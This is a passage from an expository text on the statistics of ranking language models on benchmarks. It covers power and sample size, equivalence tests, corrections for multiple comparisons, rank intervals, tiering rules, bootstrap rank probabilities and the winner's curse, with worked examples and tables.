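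Kotawala warns of a mistake that gives only half the required number of items. Suppose the true scores are 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30. A paired comparison then needs 1,028 items. Someone with only a calculator for unpaired comparisons might multiply its answer by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing. This works if the calculator gives about 1,470 items per model, which is what two independent samples need. But Kotawala's table lists 736 for three common tools, and multiplying that by 0.70 gives 515.

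Comparing one model with a fixed, exactly known score takes 736 items, so this figure leaves out the second model's variance. Kotawala attributes it to Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G\*Power and R's `pwr` package. The attribution to R, at least, is doubtful, because the documented formula for the two-sample function he names gives about 1,471, while the package's one-sample function gives 736. It is still easy to choose the wrong function, and calculating *s* and using the formula directly avoids that mistake.

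### The objection to computing power from an observed gap

In *The Abuse of Power* (2001), the statisticians John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey criticised researchers who calculate a test's power from the effect it observed. The p-value determines this power, so a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to about 50% power, and the running example's 0.08 to about 41%. Saying that A's lead was not significant but the test had only 41% power therefore adds nothing to the p-value.

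Observed power can also mislead readers who treat a non-significant result as better evidence of equality when power is high. A pair with a p-value of 0.80 has an observed power of about 6%, which is lower than that of a pair with a p-value of 0.08. These readers would therefore take the second pair as better evidence of equality, even though its data lean much more towards a difference.

Kotawala replies that he uses *N*\* to say how large a benchmark should be, not to argue that a ranking is true or false. This is a fair answer, but *N*\* is very uncertain when it is calculated from the observed gap. In the running example, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points. If the true gap is 6.4 points, about 280 items are enough. If it is 1 point, 11,800 are needed, and if it is zero, no number of items is enough.

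Choosing the gap beforehand avoids the problem. A reader might decide that gaps under 3 points do not matter and calculate how many items are needed to detect a 3-point gap. Only the disagreement rate then has to be estimated from the data, and 500 items are enough to estimate it fairly well, at between 12% and 18%. Those rates give a requirement of about 1,000 to 1,600 items. The minimum detectable difference also avoids the problem, because its formula does not depend on the observed gap (apart from a negligible effect on *s*).

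### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) write in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that reading a p-value above 0.05 as "no difference" is one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature.

Identical scores don't show that two models are equally accurate. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compares original models with compressed versions, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. In one case, on 198 items, compression made 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right. The scores were identical, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −8 to +8 points.

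An equivalence test checks whether the gap is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends first setting a margin based on the smallest effect of interest. The usual procedure then uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap below the negative margin and the other to rule out a gap above the positive margin. Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between these two limits.

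Neuhof and Benjamini suggest treating MMLU scores within 2 points as practically equivalent, and they test whether one model leads another by more than 2 points. Under this test, the ranks of their 15 models overlapped even in the analysis of 570,000 separate scores, where each model had its own rank without the margin. But failing to show a lead of more than 2 points does not prove that two models are within 2 points of each other.

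The next table applies both questions to pairs from this section, treating the items as unrelated.

| Comparison | Gap | 90% interval | Shown to be within 2 points? | Shown to lead by more than 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, 500 items | 3.0 | 0.2 to 5.8 | No | No |
| Compressed model and original, 198 items | 0.0 | −6.9 to 6.9 | No | No |
| Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, HellaSwag | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.8 | Yes | No |
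| calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b, MMLU-Pro | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.4 | Yes | No |
| calme-2.4-rys-78b and Reflection-70B, MMLU-Pro | 6.6 | 5.9 to 7.3 | No | Yes |

The two calme models in the fourth row differ significantly and are also equivalent within 2 points. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out that a difference test and an equivalence test can both succeed, or both fail. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but were equivalent within the chosen margin of 10 points. A margin that wide would make most of the top models on a leaderboard equivalent, so a claim of equivalence is hard to interpret unless the margin is stated.

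Singh used published item-level results to compare compressed models with their originals, one task at a time. In about 71% of the 1,707 comparisons, the data showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. He also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found that none came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

Singh's tables of how many items an equivalence test needs are useful but too low. For a margin *m*, and assuming that the true gap is zero, he uses the formula

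$$N = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.84)\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

The 0.84 allows a 20% chance of failure. But when the true gap is zero, the interval has a 20% chance of crossing the margin on each side, so the power is only 60%. Reaching 80% power requires replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which raises every item count by 39%. For a margin of 2 points and the typical disagreement rate of 12%, the count rises from 1,855 items to about 2,570.

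Singh also writes that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more items than showing equivalence. With the correction, showing equivalence takes about 9% more items than detecting the difference. It takes even more if the true gap is not zero, because the estimate is then centered closer to one edge of the margin.

### Why underpowered tests exaggerate the gaps they find

A small benchmark misses most small gaps and overstates the ones it detects. With 500 items, if two models' scores differ on 15% of them, a lead is significant only if it is at least about 3.4 points. If the true gap is 1 point, every significant result therefore either overstates it at least threefold or puts the wrong model ahead.

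| True gap | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant gap | Significant results that favour the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9% | 4.2 points | 6% |
| 2 points | 21% | 4.4 | 0.4% |
| 3 points | 41% | 4.6 | under 0.1% |
| 5 points | 83% | 5.5 | under 0.1% |

The average observed gap among significant results is nearly the same whether the true gap is 1 point or 3, so the size of a significant gap gives little evidence of which is true. Pairing scores by item and averaging repeated answers both reduce the exaggeration of the true gap, because they lower the threshold for significance.

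Statisticians call these errors of magnitude and errors of sign. Card and colleagues brought them to the attention of language researchers in 2020, using an example in which 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A survey of 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, and its statistically significant results exaggerate the preference slightly. A survey of 25 people detects it only about 30% of the time and exaggerates it much more.

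They then checked GLUE, a leading collection of language-understanding tests at the time. For each test, they estimated the smallest gain over the best existing model that the test could detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

| Test | Items | Best score, May 2020 | Minimum detectable difference | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
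| WNLI | 147 | 94.5% | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 91.7% | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed gain was well below what the test could reliably detect. Most of the papers did not report a significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that only about half of the claimed improvements would have been significant, though this estimate relies on disagreement rates predicted from other models.

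A gap that barely reached significance is probably exaggerated, so a follow-up benchmark whose size *N*\* is calculated from that gap will probably be too small. The 20,255 items for Gemma and Llama on HellaSwag are therefore more likely to be too few than too many.

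## From pairwise tests to rank intervals and tied groups

A leaderboard with *M* models has *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 models make 190 pairs and 100 make 4,950. A test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference between two equally good models about one time in twenty. On a leaderboard of 20 equally good models, testing every pair would therefore produce 9 or 10 false differences on average.

False claims tend to occur in groups, because a model that happens to do well on the sampled items will appear to beat several others at once. If 20 models are equally good and every pair has the same standard error, at least one pair will differ significantly on about 92% of benchmarks. With five models, the figure is about 29%. This probability of at least one false claim is called the family-wise error rate. Testing fewer pairs does not lower it if the researcher picks the pairs after seeing the scores.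 With 20 models, testing only the top model against the bottom one still produces a false claim about 92% of the time, because that pair has the widest gap.

Suppose five models answer the same 500 items. V scores 80.0%, W 79.0%, X 77.4%, Y 76.0% and Z 72.0%, and the gap between any two of them has a standard error of 1.73 points. (W and Y have the scores of models A and B in the earlier example.) Without a correction, any gap above 3.4 points is significant, so V beats Y, and V, W, X and Y all beat Z.

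### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 10 pairs, a p-value has to be below 0.005 to count as significant. The chance of at least one false claim cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 10 × 0.005, or 5%. This holds no matter how the comparisons are correlated.

The correction makes small gaps harder to detect. With five models, a gap has to reach 4.9 points to be significant, instead of 3.4. With 20 models, the p-value has to be below 0.00026, which requires a gap of 3.65 standard errors, or 6.3 points. The minimum detectable difference for 20 models rises from 4.8 points to 7.8, and detecting a true gap of 3 points requires about 3,300 items instead of 1,300. Getting a bootstrap p-value below 0.00026 requires at least about 3,800 resamples.

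Sture Holm's 1979 procedure is less strict and gives the same guarantee. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs. If that pair passes, it compares the next p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs left, and so on. The procedure stops at the first failure and leaves that pair and all later ones unresolved.

| Pair | Gap | p-value | Holm's threshold | Result |
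|---|---|---|---|---|
| V and Z | 8.0 | 0.000004 | 0.0050 | V better |
| W and Z | 7.0 | 0.00005 | 0.0056 | W better |
| X and Z | 5.4 | 0.0018 | 0.0063 | X better |
| V and Y | 4.0 | 0.021 | 0.0071 | Unresolved, stop |
| Y and Z | 4.0 | 0.021 | – | Unresolved |
| W and Y | 3.0 | 0.08 | – | Unresolved |
| V and X | 2.6 | 0.13 | – | Unresolved |
| W and X | 1.6 | 0.36 | – | Unresolved |
| X and Y | 1.4 | 0.42 | – | Unresolved |
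| V and W | 1.0 | 0.56 | – | Unresolved |

The rising thresholds still keep the chance of any false claim at or below 5%. Suppose that *m* of the pairs are truly equal. When the procedure first reaches one of them, at least *m* pairs are left, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*m*. A false claim therefore requires at least one of those *m* pairs to have a p-value below 0.05/*m*, which happens at most 5% of the time. Holm's procedure never separates fewer pairs than Bonferroni's, and here the two give the same result.

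One objection to any such correction is that the verdict on two models depends on how many others are on the leaderboard, even when nothing about the two has changed. X's lead over Z has a p-value of 0.0018, which is small enough to separate them on a leaderboard of five models. With 20 models, the same p-value would be too large unless Holm's procedure had already separated about 160 other pairs.

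The objection is right about a reader who decided in advance to compare X with Z. That reader is making one comparison and should use the uncorrected test. The correction is for claims about the whole table, and a table of 20 models offers more chances to be wrong. The problem is worse with some methods. Foucart, Elskens and Decaestecker (2025), in *Ranking the scores of algorithms with confidence*, cite the criticism that the Nemenyi test, which machine learning papers often use to compare several algorithms, gives a result for each pair that depends on how the other algorithms rank. Adding an algorithm can therefore change the evidence about a pair as well as the threshold.

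### A bootstrap for all the gaps at once

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible correlation between comparisons. On a leaderboard the comparisons share both models and items, and a bootstrap can measure how much they actually overlap. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024) describe such a method in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement*. It generalises the statistician John Tukey's 1953 method for comparing all pairs, without his assumption that the data are normal with equal variances. For a benchmark, the steps are:

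1. Draw as many items as the benchmark has, with replacement, and use the same draw for every model.
2. For each pair, subtract the observed gap from the resampled gap and divide by that pair's standard error.
3. Record the largest of these values over all pairs, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat about 10,000 times, and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the critical value *c*.
5. Give each pair the interval from *c* standard errors below its gap to *c* above it.

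In symbols, if *g* is a pair's observed gap and *g\** its gap in one resample, step 3 records

$$T = \max_{\text{pairs}} \frac{|g^{*} - g|}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

Because *c* comes from the largest deviation, all the intervals contain their true gaps at once in about 95% of benchmarks. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) use the same idea in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, which ranks models by people's votes. They call a pair resolved if its interval excludes zero. (Kotawala uses the word differently, for one pair at a time.)

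In the five-model example, *c* is about 2.73, compared with 2.81 under Bonferroni. This lowers the required gap only from 4.9 points to 4.7 and resolves the same three pairs. With 20 models and equal standard errors, *c* is about 3.54 instead of 3.65.

The gain is larger when a leaderboard lists many versions of the same models. Suppose 20 entries consist of five families of four nearly identical versions each. The 16 pairs between any two families are practically one comparison repeated 16 times. The 190 pairs then amount to about 40 different comparisons, and *c* falls to about 3.2 or less.

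Mogstad and colleagues refine the method as Holm does, by leaving out the pairs already resolved and recalculating *c* for the rest. Neuhof and Benjamini note that such resampling can give narrower intervals but needs a large enough sample. On a benchmark, two models that disagree on only a few items are a particular risk, because the standard error of their difference is poorly estimated. That pair can produce the largest value in many resamples and so widen every interval.

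### From resolved pairs to rank intervals

Holm described how to turn such tests into ranges of ranks in a 2013 report, *Confidence intervals for ranks*. With rank 1 as the best of *M* models, the rule is

$$\text{best possible rank} = 1 + \#\{\text{models significantly better}\}$$

$$\text{worst possible rank} = M - \#\{\text{models significantly worse}\}$$

On a leaderboard of five models, a model ranks third at best if two others are truly better, and third at worst if two others are truly worse. The rank interval therefore contains the true rank whenever every significant result it relies on correctly identifies the better model.

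Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) apply the same rule in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, but they number the ranks from the bottom, so rank *M* is the best. Subtracting their ranks from *M* + 1 gives the numbering used here.

| Model | Score | Uncorrected | Holm, for one model | Holm, for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 80.0% | [1,3] | [1,4] | [1,4] |
| W | 79.0% | [1,4] | [1,4] | [1,4] |
| X | 77.4% | [1,4] | [1,4] | [1,4] |
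| Y | 76.0% | [2,4] | [1,5] | [1,5] |
| Z | 72.0% | [5,5] | [5,5] | [4,5] |

Without a correction, V beats Y and Z, so its worst possible rank is 5 − 2 = 3. Y loses to V and beats Z, so its rank interval is [2,4]. After Holm's correction over all 10 pairs, only V, W and X beat Z. Y no longer beats or loses to any of the others, so it could have any rank from first to last.

A precise score does not guarantee a precise rank, because the rank also depends on how precisely the other scores are known. Mogstad and colleagues illustrate their method with five local areas in the United States, ranked by a measure of children's upward mobility. Albany has the lowest estimate, 0.331, and by far the smallest standard error, 0.002. Its rank interval is still [4,5], because Jordan's estimate of 0.413 has a standard error of 0.050, so Jordan's true value could be lower than Albany's.

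Rank intervals can also show which models belong in the top *K*. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) sorts models into those certainly in the top *K*, those certainly outside it, and those the data leave unresolved. Based on the last column of the table, V, W and X are certainly in the top four, and Y and Z are unresolved. For the top three, Z is certainly out and no model is certainly in.

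The pairwise test matters less than the correction for multiple comparisons, but it should match what the leaderboard ranks. Foucart and colleagues recommend Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction, after a preliminary test of whether the algorithms differ. In their simulations with 5 or 10 equally good algorithms and 20 or 40 test cases, this procedure gave at least one wrong rank interval in about 3% to 5% of runs. For a leaderboard of average scores, though, the paired t test that Neuhof and Benjamini use is better, because the Wilcoxon test does not compare averages.

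### Coverage for one model and coverage for all

The two Holm columns have different guarantees. For the interval in the "one model" column, an analyst picks one model and corrects only for its comparisons with the other four. Neuhof and Benjamini apply this correction separately in each direction, at half the error rate. Z's four comparisons then have p-values of 0.000004, 0.00005, 0.0018 and 0.021, and the two-sided thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. All four pass, so Z is last. In the analysis of all 10 pairs, the threshold for Y's lead over Z was below 0.01, and the comparison failed.

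A one-model interval contains that model's true rank in at least 95% of benchmarks if the analyst chose the model beforehand. The guarantee does not apply to all the intervals in the column at once. In *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018) make this point about Holm's method, which is enough for a reader interested in one institution but not for one who wants the ranks of all of them.

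The one-model intervals can conflict with each other. Z's interval of [5,5] implies that Y is better than Z, but Y's interval of [1,5] includes last place.

The gap between the two guarantees grows with the number of models. If all the models are equally good, every interval should run from 1 to *M*. In that case, with equal standard errors, at least one of the one-model intervals is too short on about 9% of benchmarks with five models, and on about 23% with 20. The models at the top and bottom of the table are the most likely to have intervals that are too short, and readers look at those models most.

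A developer who wants to know where its own model stands can use a rank interval for that model alone. A reader who picks a model after looking over the leaderboard needs intervals that cover all the ranks at once, because, as Neuhof and Benjamini explain, these stay valid whichever models the reader selects.

Even the one-model intervals tend to be wider than necessary. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true rank 95% of the time did so 98% of the time when some models were tied and 99.9% of the time when none were. So a wide rank interval reflects both a conservative method and a lack of data.

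Neither guarantee covers a model's rank on a new task. Neuhof and Benjamini have a separate method for that, which they tried on MMLU by calculating a one-model interval for each of 47 subjects. The range for a new subject runs from the 12th-best of the model's best possible ranks to the 12th-worst of its worst possible ranks. With these settings, the method guarantees only a 45% chance that the range contains the model's rank. More items would narrow the interval for each subject, but the range for a new subject could remain wide because a model's true rank may vary across subjects.

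### Why unresolved pairs do not form groups

Models whose order is unresolved cannot always be sorted into tied groups. After Holm's correction, X and Y are unresolved, and so are Y and Z, but X is significantly better than Z. If X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z, so calling both unresolved pairs tied would imply that X and Z are tied too.

The uncorrected results have the same problem higher up the table. V and W are unresolved, as are W and Y, but V beats Y. Small gaps can add up to a large one, so this is normal on any crowded leaderboard.

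Two algorithms can be ordered if their rank intervals do not overlap, but if the intervals overlap, the reader still has to check the pairwise result. In the example, X's interval of [1,4] and Z's of [4,5] share rank 4, although X beats Z. This contradicts Foucart and colleagues, who write that algorithms with overlapping rank intervals cannot be conclusively ranked.

The full result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of models and leaves the others unordered. Here, the only orderings are that V, W and X are each better than Z. Grouping the models requires an additional rule, and different rules give different groups from the same tests.

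### Letters, tiers and clusters

| Rule | Uncorrected tests | After Holm |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping groups with letters | a: V, W, X; b: W, X, Y; c: Z | a: V, W, X, Y; b: Y, Z |
| Tiers built from the top | V, W, X / Y / Z | V, W, X, Y / Z |
| Tiers built from the bottom | V / W, X, Y / Z | V, W, X / Y, Z |
| Machine-translation clusters | V, W, X, Y / Z | V, W, X, Y, Z |

With letters, a model can be in several groups. Two models share a letter exactly when their order is unresolved, so after Holm's correction V, W and X have the letter *a*, Z has *b*, and Y has both. Lettering is the only rule in the table that keeps every pairwise result, but it becomes hard to read with 20 models, some of which may need four or five letters. If standard errors vary, a group can also skip a model in the middle of the ranking. For instance, the order of the first and third models may be unresolved while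 the second is significantly better than the third, to which it is closely related.

Disjoint tiers put each model in only one group. One way to build them is from the top, by grouping the highest-scoring model with every model that is not significantly worse than it, then repeating with the remaining models. After Holm's correction, this puts Y in the top tier and leaves Z alone, whereas building from the bottom puts Y with Z.

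Both versions suggest an order that the tests did not establish. Tiers built from the top place Y above Z, and tiers built from the bottom place X above Y. Tiers built from the top also treat equal score gaps differently. V leads Y by 4.0 points and they share a tier, but Y leads Z by 4.0 points and they are in different tiers.

The annual WMT machine-translation contests have used a stricter rule for their clusters. The organisers draw a line only where every system above it significantly outperforms every system below it. The uncorrected results allow one such line, just above Z. After Holm's correction there is none, because Y no longer significantly beats Z and no line further up meets the rule.

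So a cluster boundary is reliable, unlike a tier boundary, but sharing a cluster is weak evidence that two models perform similarly. After Holm's correction, V and Z are in the same cluster even though V leads by 8.0 points and is significantly better. A single model with an intermediate score can join two groups that are otherwise clearly separate.

Some leaderboards identify only a leading group. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 models by how efficiently their programs run. It resamples whole problems, applies Holm's correction to the 78 pairs of models, and calls a model a tied leader if no other model beats it significantly. In the five-model example, the tied leaders after Holm's correction are V, W, X and Y.

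Under this rule, a model can be a tied leader because there is too little data on it. On one of PerfArena's two sets of problems, GPT-5.4 mini was a tied leader for speed, although its programs had only a 31% average chance of being faster than another model's. Two models with chances of 44% and 45% were not tied leaders. Rua and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 mini had solved only 24 of the 70 tasks, too few for the tests to separate it from the top model. The leading group therefore contains the models that the tests have not ruled out, and some of these may be poor.

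### Why one error bar per model is not enough

A paired comparison depends on how often the two models disagree, and Wang points out that one error bar per model cannot in general represent this. A chart of such bars is therefore not a reliable substitute for groups, even though it lets readers compare any two models. For example, some leaderboards he discusses calculate each model's bar from its paired comparison with a fixed baseline. If two models are similar to each other but very different from the baseline, their bars are much too wide for comparing them with each other.

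Adjusting the lengths of the bars does not solve the problem. Suppose two developers each have two closely related models on a leaderboard. Models from the same developer rarely differ in which items they get right, so a gap of 1 point between them is significant, while a gap between models from different developers must reach 3.4 points. For two bars to stop overlapping just as the gap becomes significant, their half-widths must add up to the threshold. Half-widths of 0.5 points work within each developer's pair, but they make a gap of just over 1 point between developers look significant. Widening them to 1.7 points corrects the comparison between developers but hides significant gaps of 1 to 3.4 points within a pair.

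Unequal half-widths don't work either. The four half-widths would have to total 1 + 1 = 2 points when models are paired within each developer, but 3.4 + 3.4 = 6.8 points when each model is paired with one from the other developer. Four models form six pairs, and four half-widths cannot generally satisfy six conditions.

Wang adds that this is less of a problem for language models than it could be, because the noise in the gap between two scores is usually close to what his rule of thumb predicts. One error bar per model can therefore still be useful, except for closely related models such as the two calme models on MMLU-Pro.

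In the five-model example, every pair has the same standard error and must differ by 4.7 points to be resolved under the simultaneous bootstrap. Bars extending about 2.4 points on each side of every score therefore overlap exactly when a pair is unresolved. The chart needs a label saying that the bars are for comparing models, because they are not confidence intervals for the scores. V's confidence interval, for example, would extend 3.5 points each way.

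## Resampling the whole ranking, and why the top score is too high

Pairwise tests produce rank intervals indirectly, by counting how many models are significantly better or worse than a given one. A more direct method is to resample the whole leaderboard:

1. Draw as many items as the benchmark has, with replacement, and use the same draw for every model.
2. Average each model's scores on the drawn items and rank the models.
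3. Record every model's rank. If several models tie, split the ranks they occupy equally among them.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

A model's probability of taking a given rank, or rank probability, is the share of resamples in which it takes that rank. In the five-model example from the previous section, V comes first in about 69% of resamples, W in 27%, X in 3% and Y in under 1%. The middle 95% of V's ranks runs from first to third, whereas Holm's correction for all five models gave a range of first to fourth.

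Small choices in the procedure affect the numbers. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of programming tests, gives every tied model the better rank instead of splitting the ranks, so the first-place probabilities of its three leading models (0.57, 0.35 and 0.11) add up to more than 1. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) had results for one model on only three prompts. Of its 10,000 resamples, 417 contained none of those prompts, so they could not produce a full ranking.

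A system's probability of ranking first depends on every other system, not just the runner-up. *What Comes Next?* (2026) tests 32 systems on continuing stories in several media. Its leader beats the runner-up in 89.1% of resamples but comes first in only 88.1%, because in 1% of resamples it beats the runner-up but loses to another system.

### Why a rank probability is not the chance of being best

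Both *What Comes Next?* and *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* warn that these shares are not posterior probabilities (the probability that something is true given the data). V's 69% does not mean that V has a 69% chance of being the best of the five models.

Suppose two models are equally good. One of them leads on the benchmark by luck, and every resample comes from the data that contain this lead. The share of resamples in which the leader ranks first is then equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%, so it is at least 90% on one benchmark in five.

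The probability that a model is best also depends on which gaps were plausible before anyone saw the scores. For two models, the share of bootstrap resamples in which one leads is close to the probability a Bayesian would calculate by assuming that all gaps were equally plausible beforehand, so that a gap of 40 points was as likely as a gap of 1. Most gaps at the top of a crowded leaderboard are small, so this assumption is poor and makes the leader look too secure.

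Like any bootstrap result, a rank probability depends on what the analyst resamples. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) resamples whole tasks to see how much the choice of tasks matters. The model TGTree comes first in 52% of resamples and the model Pause-2 in 42%. Leaving out one task, the yes-or-no question set BoolQ, changes these figures to 27% and 67%.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails near ties

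On a benchmark of 500 right-or-wrong items, changing the result on one item moves a model's average by 0.2 points. This may not change the model's rank, or it may move the model past several others with nearly the same score. Because ranks jump when averages cross, the bootstrap is less reliable for ranks when models are close.

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, worked out when the method fails. The problem is easiest to see with two models. Let Δ be A's true lead over B, *s* the standard error of the gap, and *Z* the luck in this particular benchmark, measured in standard errors. The observed gap is then Δ + *sZ*. The probability that A would lead on a new benchmark of the same size, and the bootstrap's estimate of it, are approximately

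$$\text{truth} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right), \qquad \text{bootstrap} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s} + Z\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If A is far better than B, Δ/*s* is large and both values are close to 1. If the models are equally good, the truth is 0.5, but the bootstrap gives Φ(*Z*), which could be anything from 0 to 1.

Adding more items does not solve this. It shrinks *s*, but *Z* is already measured in standard errors, so it varies as much with 50,000 items as with 500. The bootstrap works well for a single gap because the interval only has to reflect how far the estimate might be from the true gap. But a rank probability near a tie depends on which side of zero the gap falls, and the observed gap shifts every resample towards one side.

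Hall and Miller illustrate the effect with five equally good candidates. If one scores a single standard error too high and the other four score exactly their true values, that candidate's average rank across the resamples is 1.95 when it should be 3. The variance of its rank is 1.4 instead of 2, so the bootstrap also understates the uncertainty in its position.

Neuhof and Benjamini measured how much this matters by simulating leaderboards of 10 and 30 models, some with identical true scores. If five models tie for the top score, each has a true rank of 1 to 5, so a correct interval must include all five ranks.

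| Method | Coverage with ties | Coverage without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Middle range of bootstrapped ranks | 66% | 98% |
| Pairwise tests with Holm's correction | 98% | 99.9% |

These figures are averages over many settings, with target coverage between 90% and 98%. For 30 models with ties and a target of 95%, the bootstrap's coverage was about 57% with 10 scores per model and no better with 200.

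The intervals are too short because each model's luck on the original items carries over into the resamples. The strict definition of a correct interval does not explain the shortfall. If all 30 models were tied and the bootstrap reflected this, each would come first in 3.3% of resamples. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it would still include first place.

### Drawing fewer items than the benchmark has

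One remedy is the *m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap, in which each resample contains only *m* items from a benchmark of *N*. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to leaderboards, setting *m* to *N*^0.9, rounded down, which gives 268 items for a benchmark of 500. As before, every model is scored on the same items in each resample.

In the two-model case, the bootstrap's estimate becomes

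$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\left(\frac{\Delta}{s} + Z\right)\right)$$

The square root is less than 1, so it reduces the influence of *Z*. If the models are tied and *m* is a tiny fraction of *N*, the estimate is close to the correct 0.5 however lucky the leader was. If one model is truly better, Δ/*s* grows with the size of the benchmark, and that model still wins nearly every resample as long as *m* is also large.

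Smaller resamples can make rank intervals much longer. Hall and Miller ranked 75 schools in New South Wales by the share of final exams that earned a credit. The ordinary bootstrap gave 95% intervals that averaged more than 14 places. Resampling only 35.5% as many exams made the intervals 58% longer on average, and the longest covered 81% of the possible ranks. Hall and Miller argue that the longer intervals better indicate the true uncertainty.

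Using resamples of 268 items on a 500-item benchmark only partly fixes the problem. The square root of 268/500 is 0.73, so much of the original luck remains. If two models are equally good, the leader still comes first in at least 90% of resamples on about 8% of benchmarks, compared with 20% under the ordinary bootstrap. The theory requires *m*/*N* to approach zero, but with *m* = *N*^0.9 the ratio falls very slowly. It is still about 40% on a benchmark of 10,000 items.

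### From rank probabilities to tiers

Xu and colleagues put the results in a rank probability matrix, with one row per model and one column per rank. To get a model's 80% rank interval, they add up its probabilities starting from first place. The interval begins at the rank where the total reaches 10% and ends at the rank where it reaches 90%.

The table shows the five-model example, assuming that the resampled scores vary normally.

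| Model | Score | First place, 500 items drawn | First place, 268 drawn | 80% rank interval, 268 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 80.0% | 69% | 61% | [1,3] |
| W | 79.0% | 27% | 30% | [1,3] |
| X | 77.4% | 3% | 7% | [2,4] |
| Y | 76.0% | under 1% | 1% | [3,4] |
| Z | 72.0% | 0% | 0% | [5,5] |

Their common-intersection rule then sorts the models into tiers, working down the leaderboard from the top model. A model joins the current tier if its interval includes a rank that all the intervals already in the tier share. Otherwise it starts a new tier. Models with identical scores always stay together. The intervals of V, W, X and Y all include third place, so these four form the top tier, and Z is alone in the second.

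Requiring a rank common to every interval in a tier prevents a long chain of overlapping intervals from forming a single tier. If three models had the intervals [1,3], [3,5] and [5,7], each interval would overlap the next, but no rank is in all three, so the third model would start a new tier.

The tier boundaries can depend on very small differences. V comes third or lower in about 11% of the smaller resamples. If that share dropped below 10%, V's interval would end at second place and no longer overlap with Y's, so Y would start a tier of its own even if nothing about Y had changed.

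Xu and colleagues state that their rank intervals do not provide simultaneous confidence coverage. An 80% interval shows where a model ranked in most resamples, but it does not necessarily have an 80% chance of containing the true rank. The matrix is useful for showing how unsettled the order is, but the intervals from corrected pairwise tests are a better basis for claiming that one model ranks above another, because their error rate is known.

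### The assumption of exact ties

Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough items, their rule almost certainly finds the true tiers. The proof assumes that the items are independent draws, that the models fall into groups with exactly equal true scores, and that the gaps between these groups stay the same size as the benchmark grows. Xu and colleagues describe exact ties as an idealisation of models too close to tell apart, so sharing a tier means only that the models' order is unresolved.

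Hall and Miller show that smaller resamples are guaranteed to work only if every true gap is either much larger than the noise on *m* items or much smaller than the noise on *N* items. This assumption excludes gaps about the same size as the noise, which are the ones that matter most near the top of a leaderboard. If V's true lead over W is 1 point, for example, it meets neither condition, because it is 0.58 standard errors on the full benchmark and 0.42 on 268 items.

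Making *m* smaller helps with ties but makes real differences harder to detect. Xu and colleagues show this with two simulated models on 500 items. If the true scores are 50% and 60%, the better model would lead on about 99.9% of benchmarks, but it comes first in only 96.9% of resamples of 268 items and 80.8% of resamples of 41. The best *m* therefore depends on how close the true scores are, which the analyst is trying to find out.

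### The winner's curse

When ranks are uncertain, the top score also tends to be too high. Suppose five models all have a true score of 76%, and the gap between any two has a standard error of 1.73 points. Each model's score averages 76%, but the model that comes first was usually lucky with the items, and its score averages 77.4%. The last-place score averages 74.6%. With 20 equally good models, the top score averages 78.3%, because the luckiest of 20 tends to be luckier than the luckiest of five.

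This is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value. Small benchmarks exaggerate statistically significant gaps for the same reason. Keeping the test items private does not prevent this inflation, because it comes from sampling noise and not from models having seen the items.

The inflation nearly disappears if one model is far ahead, because that model would come first with or without luck. When the leaders are tied, halving the inflation takes about four times as many items.

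### Correcting the score at each rank

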